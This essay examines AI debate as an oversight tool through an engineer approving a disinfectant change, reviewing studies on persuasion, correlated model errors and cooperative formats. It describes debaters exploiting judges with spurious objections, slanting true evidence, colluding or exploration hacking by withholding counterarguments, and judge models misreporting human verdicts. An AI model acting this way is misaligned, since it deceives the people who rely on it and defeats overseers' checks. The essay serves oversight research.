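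Results from other training experiments vary. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) was the first to report that training models to win debates made verdicts more accurate, after an earlier attempt had failed to show a significant gain. According to Kenton and colleagues, solutions improved in a 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues point out that this experiment used easier problems, most of which the model could already solve, so it had less to learn about mathematics.

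The judges in these training experiments were AI models. A human judge would probably notice if a solution contained remarks written in her name, and might not take the capital letters seriously. But people also get tired, can feel embarrassed, and have loyalties, and a debater trained against human judges would presumably learn to exploit those weaknesses.

### How persuasive AI already is with people

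Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, measured how well current models persuade people when nobody argues back. Their four experiments covered 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a human or an AI that argued for it, and rated it again. The human persuaders included members of the public, professional fundraisers, and 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions.

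The elite debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points compared with a chat about something else, and the AI models moved it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The debaters had chosen the topics, spent about eight hours on paid research, and stood to win up to £1,000. Forty-three of them returned after training with a tool that showed what the AI would have said in their place, and the AI still beat them by 4.1 points. In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to a charity. Compared with a chat about something else, talking to the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, and talking to a professional fundraiser raised it by about 7 pence.

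The AI's advantage seems to come mostly from volume. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to similar lengths and speeds, it did no better than the debaters who had trained against it. It also made fewer checkable claims, 12 per conversation instead of about 37. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of checkable claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in how much opinions moved, compared with 75 per cent for the number of accurate claims.

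People could hardly tell when the claims were wrong. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with people's feeling that the persuader had lied or made things up. Their feeling that they had learned a lot was as closely associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

These conversations had no opponent, and most were about policies, which have no answer key, so they don't show that an AI would beat an equally capable AI or lead a judge to the wrong verdict. In the experiments with hidden stories, AI judges became more accurate when both debaters became more persuasive. The AI's effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 in the conversations that the team followed up after five to ten months. An engineer who signs the same afternoon, however, would decide before the effect had time to fade.

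The result about volume is still a problem for debate. If the first AI makes 37 claims about the disinfectant, the opponent can either answer each one, giving the engineer more to read, or leave most of them unanswered. Narrowing the dispute to a single step avoids this, because only the claims about that step count. A limit on the number of claims might work better than a limit on words, because it would leave the opponent room to explain one objection properly.

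### A right verdict from slanted evidence

Suppose the change to the disinfectant is safe, and the engineer approves it after the opponent's attack fails. Ten published trials support the change, seven by a wide margin and three, all in cold water, only narrowly. The first AI cited four of the seven and none of the three. It wrote that the treatment kills 99.9 per cent of microbes rather than that one in a thousand survives. Everything it told her was true, and her conclusion is correct.

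Holland and colleagues argue that even when the judge reaches the correct verdict, a debater can still choose which true claims to present, how to frame them and in what order. The usual accuracy scores would count such a debate as a success.

There is a good case that nothing illegitimate happened. Every explanation leaves most things out, and a full account of all ten trials would have been less useful to a busy engineer. Each trial the AI cited is a reason to believe that the change is safe. The opponent was free to bring up the cold-water trials and would have gained by doing so if they could have changed her mind. Its silence suggests that they couldn't. A debate may be fair even when each side argues only its own case, as barristers do in court.

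Kenton and colleagues go further and accept that their critic may lie, comparing it to a defence attorney who argues as strongly as possible whatever the facts. They want the procedure to produce an author whose first answer is correct, and they discard the rest of the exchange once training is over. This is reasonable in training, where the audience is a model and the exchange serves only to produce a reward. It doesn't apply to the engineer, because she reads the exchange and forms her beliefs from it.

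The case against is that if the cold-water trials had failed, the first AI could still have cited the same four trials and the same 99.9 per cent, and she would have found its presentation just as convincing. Her confidence in it therefore didn't depend on the evidence that mattered most for her plant. A defender of the procedure will answer that the opponent would then have spoken up. Perhaps it would have, but only if it knew about the cold-water trials and expected her to understand why they mattered. The first AI's slant is then harmless only because of the opponent, and she has no separate reason to trust what the first AI showed her.

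A second objection is that even a perfect opponent has no incentive to expose a slant that doesn't affect the verdict. The engineer now believes the margin is wide in all seasons, so she cancels the extra water samples she had planned for January. Neither AI had any reason to correct her, because they were competing over whether the change was safe, and it was. Cross-examination therefore doesn't protect her other beliefs, such as how large the margin is, which supplier is best or how far to trust the first AI next time.

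People who think manipulation wrongs a person whatever its results will say that the AI's reasons for choosing its words also matter. The AI respects the judge's ability to decide for herself if it leaves out six trials to save her time, but not if it leaves out three because they might make her hesitate. This distinction seems right, but it is hard to apply to a trained debater, because its way of presenting evidence may have won debates in training by being clear or by being one-sided.

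A more practical test is to show the engineer what the first AI left out and ask whether she would decide the same way. If she would still sign, for much the same reasons and with the same precautions, the slant doesn't seem to have harmed her. If she would still sign but would restore the January samples, the verdict was right but she was misled. By this test, the influence in the example was legitimate in winning her approval but illegitimate in what it led her to believe about winter. The test deals with selection and framing. Pressure needs separate treatment, since someone who signed because jargon made her feel foolish might well sign again.

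The test also suggests a remedy. The opponent exposes a slant only if it affects the question under debate, so the engineer should widen the question before the debate. Instead of asking whether the change is safe, she can ask how large the safety margin is in January and what monitoring the change requires. The opponent then has a reason to mention the cold-water trials. Each added question makes the debate longer and gives her more to judge, so she can do this only for beliefs she expects to act on.

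## What if the two AIs collude or share the same mistakes?

A question about the safety margin in January helps the engineer only if the opponent knows about the cold-water trials and is willing to mention them. The opponent may collude by keeping quiet about a flaw it knows of, or it may miss the flaw because it shares the first AI's blind spot. In both cases, the engineer sees an attack that finds nothing serious. A stronger incentive to object can break up collusion, but it can't make an AI notice an error that it also believes.

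### Why would a rival keep quiet?

A zero-sum reward gives each debater a reason to point out the other's mistakes. Suppose the winner scores +1 and the loser −1, and each debater has an even chance of winning if neither raises a convincing objection, for an average score of 0. If step 23 is wrong and the opponent can show it, the opponent scores nearly +1 on average by objecting and 0 by staying silent. An agreement to stay silent would be unstable, because either debater could gain by breaking it.

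Repeated dealings can sustain collusion between businesses. Two firms that sell the same chemical may keep prices high for years because each knows that undercutting the other would start a price war and leave both poorer. In a strictly zero-sum debate, the two scores always add up to zero, so the debaters cannot both gain by colluding. If they care only about the score, they have no reason to collude, even if they meet thousands of times.

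But silence doesn't lower the debaters' combined score either, so if both want something besides the score, such as keeping a certain kind of argument away from the judge, they can get it by staying silent. If they meet repeatedly, each can also punish the other for speaking up. The reward may also not be quite zero-sum. For example, giving both debaters a bonus for short debates would reward them for leaving things out.

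When one model plays both sides in training, as in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, the two copies' scores add up to zero, so the model as a whole gains nothing when one copy exposes the other's error. Training still favours exposure, because it adjusts the model according to each side's score, and the side that names the error scores more. But training can reinforce an objection only if the model sometimes raises it. If neither copy ever raises a certain kind of objection, both can keep omitting it without having agreed to.

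### What would training have to show?

The safety case sketch focuses mostly on the deliberate version of this, called exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying a highly rewarded strategy so that training won't reinforce it. For example, a debater might withhold good counterarguments to keep people from learning about them.

To rule out collusion, the developer needs evidence that the debaters aren't passing up substantial reward, which the sketch calls an exploration guarantee. A debater that hides a flaw could score more by pointing it out, so showing that no other strategy would score much higher is evidence against collusion. This doesn't require determining the model's goals.

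The sketch calls the lack of such a guarantee "a major gap" and offers only early ideas for filling it. A developer could train one debater further while keeping the other fixed. A large drop in the fixed debater's win rate would suggest that winning moves had gone unused. A developer could also build models that hold back on purpose and test whether its methods expose them. Even with a guarantee, the developer would need a good judge, because a debater that has explored every strategy will have learned to use jargon if the judge rewards it.

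The judge could also collude with the debaters. In training, the judge is often a model that predicts what people would decide, and it might misreport their judgement to help the debaters. Zero-sum reward wouldn't prevent this, because the scores themselves would be wrong. The sketch suggests testing whether the judge model is capable of such deception, but leaves open whether that would work for very capable judges. It acknowledges that it does little to address this kind of collusion, and expresses the hope that a judge much weaker than the debaters would be incapable of it. The engineer is a human judge, so this can't happen in her own debate, but it could have happened when her two AIs were trained.

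Once the engineer is using the two AIs, they may no longer be rewarded for winning, so she relies on habits they formed in training. The sketch therefore proposes that the developer keep running debates on the system's real work and retraining it on the results. It also proposes resetting the system's working environment between tasks to make coordination across tasks harder. It acknowledges that copies might still coordinate without communicating, because they are the same system. The engineer can at least ask the developer whether this retraining continues and whether the two AIs share any memory or channel outside the transcript she reads.

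### How often do models make the same mistake?

Shared blind spots need no intent. Two AIs that learned from the same misprinted table will both miss the error.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) looks for shared mistakes by measuring how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a question wrong. It uses two public collections of answers to multiple-choice questions. In one, with 71 models and four options per question, pairs of models chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected if they picked at random among the wrong answers. In the other, with 349 models and mostly ten options, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent.

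More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often. In the four-option collection, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on wrong answers about 13 percentage points more often than two average models. Mistakes in the answer keys may explain some of this, since accurate models will agree on a right answer that the key marks as wrong.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy. They started from an existing measure called error consistency:

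k = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Agreement here means that both models are right or both are wrong. If two models are each right 90 per cent of the time and their errors are unrelated, they will agree on 82 per cent of questions. If they instead agree on 91 per cent, k is 0.5, and the second model is wrong on 55 per cent of the questions that the first gets wrong, rather than 10 per cent. Goel and colleagues refined the measure to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement and to account for the probability each model gives to each answer. By this measure, models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable. Both studies date from the first half of 2025, so we can't tell from them whether the trend has continued.

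Recent results on one subject are consistent with the worry that AIs share mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4 per cent, though sometimes perhaps by luck. This is a good reason to let a dissenting model make its case instead of outvoting it, but the results don't show whether a judge would believe the dissenter.

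An AI judge may also share the debaters' mistakes. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' answers without an answer key. All nine gave higher scores to models more like themselves, even after accounting for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71 per cent of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67 per cent of a Llama model's, although the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice version of the test.

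None of these figures measures how many of the first AI's errors the engineer's opposing AI would miss. The 60 per cent from Kim and colleagues covers only questions that both models got wrong. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, come closer to measuring this. They asked pairs of models whether answers written by GPT-4 contained an error, then calculated how many mistakes would remain if a perfect referee sided with whichever model was right. Mistakes fell by between 18 and 77 per cent, depending on the pair and the task, and fell further when the models came from different companies.

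When two models both get a yes-or-no question wrong, they have given the same answer. If the reduction is relative to the better model in each pair, the other model shared between 23 and 82 per cent of the better model's mistakes. This is only a rough guide to blind spots, because an opponent trying to win might look harder and find more mistakes, and because a model can get a yes-or-no question right by guessing.

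### What do shared blind spots do to survival?

The earlier formula for the engineer's confidence used p for her initial confidence, f for the chance that a true claim wrongly falls, and d for the chance that the opponent refutes a false one. Now let b be the share of flaws that neither AI can see. If a claim with such a flaw always survives, a false claim survives one opponent with probability

b + (1 − b)(1 − d),

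where d now applies only to the flaws that the AIs can see. The table uses the earlier illustrative values (p = 0.5, f = 0.1 and d = 0.8) and assumes that two opponents succeed or fail independently on flaws that both can see.

| Flaws that the AIs cannot see | Confidence after one opponent | Confidence after two opponents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| Half, the same for both opponents | 0.60 | 0.61 |
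| Half, unrelated between the opponents | 0.60 | 0.69 |

A second opponent is very useful if it shares none of the first one's blind spots, but adds almost nothing if it has the same ones. In the latter case, a third would lower her confidence to 0.59, because each added opponent might reject a true claim, while claims with invisible flaws are still accepted. If mistaken objections also led to the rejection of one in ten claims with invisible flaws, her confidence would be 0.62 with one opponent and 0.66 with two, and no number of opponents could raise it above 0.67.

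Chen and colleagues' results imply that b lies between 0.23 and 0.82. If b were 0.23, her confidence in a claim that survived one opponent would rise to 0.70, but if b were 0.82, it would rise only to 0.51.

The same objection applies to the final check in the safety case sketch. Before anyone uses a research paper written by the AI, a version of the model debates the paper several times, and the paper has to pass every time. Repeating the debate catches errors that the model misses by chance, but probably not errors that it misses every time.

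The engineer's case may be worse than an average over all possible flaws suggests. If the first AI was sincere, any error left in its calculation is one it missed. A copy of the same model is probably worse at finding those errors than at finding errors in general.

### Models that discuss instead of compete

Much of the evidence that models can persuade one another to accept errors comes from a different kind of exchange, usually called multi-agent debate. In its cooperative form, several models answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own, and then a majority vote or another automatic rule picks the final answer. The models don't gain by refuting one another, and one can give up a right answer because the others disagree. In the 2018 proposal, an AI debater that gave up a right answer would usually lose the debate.

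In *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate*, Li, Liu and Yuen (2026) put three copies of one model through three rounds of such discussion. One panel, of GLM-4.6 copies, started with the right majority answer on 152 of 200 questions and a wrong one on 48. The discussion overturned 6 of the right majorities and corrected 5 of the wrong ones, so about 96 per cent of the right majorities and 90 per cent of the wrong ones survived. An answer's survival therefore multiplied the odds that it was right by only about 1.07.

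That panel did worse than most. Across 6,925 discussions with various models, the copies corrected about 800 wrong majority answers and abandoned about 250 right ones, which raised accuracy by roughly eight percentage points overall. So copies do catch some of one another's errors, perhaps mainly random ones. The risk of abandoning a right majority answer also varies a lot between models. The one DeepSeek model in the study never did so, while the six Qwen models abandoned a quarter of theirs on average.

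In *M3MAD-Bench*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) examined why 100 discussions failed. In 65 of them, the models reinforced one another's false assumptions. In another 17, the right answer came up, but the automatic procedure for choosing the final answer missed it. The sample contained only failures, so it doesn't show how often discussions fail. The figures also combine cooperative formats with an adversarial one, so they don't show that rivalry would have prevented those 65 failures.

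The adversarial format, in which the researchers told one model to play devil's advocate, did worse than cooperation. GPT-4o-mini averaged 60.1 per cent on text questions in this format, compared with 66.2 per cent when it answered alone and 68.7 per cent after cooperative discussion. But the researchers only told the model to disagree and didn't train it to find errors. They also used mostly small models and no human judge. The result suggests that telling a second AI to object doesn't ensure good objections, but it is weaker evidence about a trained opponent that wins only when the engineer confirms the error.

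### Four possible remedies

The engineer could buy the opponent from a different developer. The two AIs would then not share weights, which should help against collusion but seems to help less against shared mistakes. In the four-option collection that Kim and colleagues studied, two models from the same company chose the same wrong answer only about 2 percentage points more often than models from different companies. In the ten-option collection, sharing a company added about 7 points, and sharing a base architecture added about 8 more.

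Products from different companies may also run on the same underlying model. In the four-option collection, one model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models. A utility that wants an independent opposing AI should ask which underlying model each product uses.

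Mixing models can also add a weaker one to the panel. In *M3MAD-Bench*, cooperative panels of different models averaged 72.9 per cent on text questions, no better than the best panel made of a single model. Mixed adversarial panels did worse than the best single-model panel on text questions (62.4 against 66.2 per cent) but better on questions with images (49.6 against 46.0 per cent).

The formula shows the same trade-off. Suppose an opponent from another company overlooks a quarter of the flaws instead of half, but refutes just 60 per cent of those it sees. The engineer's confidence in a surviving claim would be 0.62, hardly better than the 0.60 from the stronger opponent with more blind spots.

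Planting errors is a direct way to measure how well the opponent detects them. Someone adds known flaws to some sound calculations, mixes these with unaltered ones, and counts how often the opponent exposes the flaws and how often it discredits a sound calculation. If it catches all of 59 planted errors, the utility can be 95 per cent confident that it misses fewer than one in twenty errors of that kind.

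Planted errors can be easier to catch than sincere ones, as they were in Zhang and colleagues' simulations, so a better test would include mistakes that the first AI made sincerely on questions that people have since settled. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) provides material for such tests. It contains long solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban, in which experts have marked the errors. Some of the errors are still planted, because the researchers told models to insert them and had experts review the results. With the errors marked, a tester can see whether the opposing AI found the real flaw or defeated a bad solution with a bad objection, which would make it look more useful than it is.

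Planted errors could also help tell collusion from a blind spot. The tester can show the opponent the flawed calculation outside the debate and ask it to find the error. If it names the error there but not in the debate, it may be colluding, or it may expect the judge not to understand the objection. If it doesn't name the error in either setting, a blind spot is more likely, although an AI that recognises the test might hide what it knows.

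Comparing the two AIs' findings can't replace a test with known errors. Suppose a set of calculations contains 100 errors, and neither AI can detect 50 of them. Each AI finds 40 of the other 50, including 32 that both find. A standard method for estimating a hidden total from two overlapping searches gives 40 × 40 / 32 = 50 errors. Since the AIs found 48 different errors between them, they would appear to have missed only two, when they had actually missed 52.

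A larger reward for refutation is meant to discourage collusion, since an AI that stays silent about its opponent's errors gives up more. But it doesn't help with blind spots the two AIs share, and it encourages spurious objections like those the critics raised in Kenton and colleagues' study.

Competition also doesn't guarantee that the judge learns anything. Chen and colleagues prove this with a model in which debaters can say anything without penalty. If the judge ignores the debaters, they have no reason to say anything informative, which leaves her no reason to start listening. No one gains by changing strategy alone, so in the worst case a competitive reward brings no improvement. Chen and colleagues note that other researchers have found competitive debate informative in practice. Accepting only objections that the engineer can check makes the worst case less likely, because the opponent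 can't make those objections succeed by talk alone.

Human spot checks are the best protection against shared blind spots. The utility could send a chemist a random sample of calculations that survived cross-examination and have each one checked in full, instead of checking a few random steps. This measures how often surviving claims are false, regardless of whether the cause was collusion, a blind spot or the engineer's own mistake. Kim and colleagues similarly advise measuring an AI judge's error rate against known answers, separately for each combination of model and judge.

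A small sample can reveal a high error rate. If only 60 per cent of surviving claims were true, the chance that ten randomly chosen ones would all be true is 0.6 per cent. Ruling out a lower error rate takes a larger sample. For a rate of one in twenty, it takes 59 correct results in a row, as with planted errors. The chemist may also have learned from the misprinted table, so for the most important steps, a laboratory test in water at 5 degrees would be better than another opinion.

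### Should the AIs work together instead?

Asking two AIs to settle their disagreement honestly might avoid the bluffing and exaggeration that can occur when they compete. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared this approach with debate on 620 difficult questions where two strong models disagreed and exactly one was right. In debate, each model had to defend its first answer. In the cooperative format, each looked for the point their disagreement depended on and could then keep its answer or adopt the other's. A weaker AI model read the exchange and decided which answer was right.

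The judges were right 62.1 per cent of the time after cooperation, 57.0 per cent after reading separate arguments from the two models with no interaction, 49.2 per cent after debate, and 19.6 per cent alone. The case for cooperation is that a weak judge may be unable to follow two expert arguments, while an expert that is free to change its mind can recognise a good reason. In the engineer's case, the two AIs might find that they disagree only about whether the table in step 23 covers cold water, which she can check.

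But the judges contributed little, since the models agreed in at least 96 per cent of cases and one judge accepted the agreed answer 605 times out of 607. That judge was therefore right almost only when the models had agreed on the right answer, and in a large share of cases they agreed on a wrong one. Always believing the stronger model in each pair would have been right 64.6 per cent of the time, slightly more often than the judges were after cooperation, though a user may not know in advance which model is stronger. With GPT-4 as a stronger judge, debate did slightly better than cooperation, so the result may not apply to an engineer who can check evidence herself.

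The experiment also doesn't test what happens when the two AIs collude or share a mistake. Jiang and colleagues assume that both models are honest, and they included only questions on which one model was right. If both AIs had made the same mistake about the disinfectant, they would have had no disagreement to resolve.

Chen and colleagues tested a format in which the models cooperate but aren't pushed to agree. Each model supplies evidence the other missed, accepts the other's good points and names possible weaknesses in its own case, while software checks quotations. The judge still sees any disagreement. In their error-finding tests, this was the only format that did better on average than the stronger model alone. For four of the six pairs of models, the competitive format scored 14 to 45 points lower than the stronger model alone, on a measure that gives extra weight to catching errors.

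In theory, this format rewards each model for reducing uncertainty about the truth. A developer can't measure that reward without knowing the truth, so Chen and colleagues instructed the models to reduce uncertainty instead. That may be enough for models that follow instructions honestly, but debate was meant to work without assuming honesty.

If the second AI is a partner rather than a rival, the engineer also can't treat its silence about the other thirty-nine steps as a sign that they are correct. The partner may have checked them and found no error, or it may have accepted them just to move the discussion along, which a rival has no reason to do.

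She could combine the formats. The two AIs could first work together to correct slips and narrow their disagreement. A third AI, from another developer and with no part in that discussion, could then look for errors in the agreed calculation and be rewarded only for those that she or a chemist confirms. None of these experiments tested that combination. It would cost more, and the third AI might still have learned from the misprinted table.
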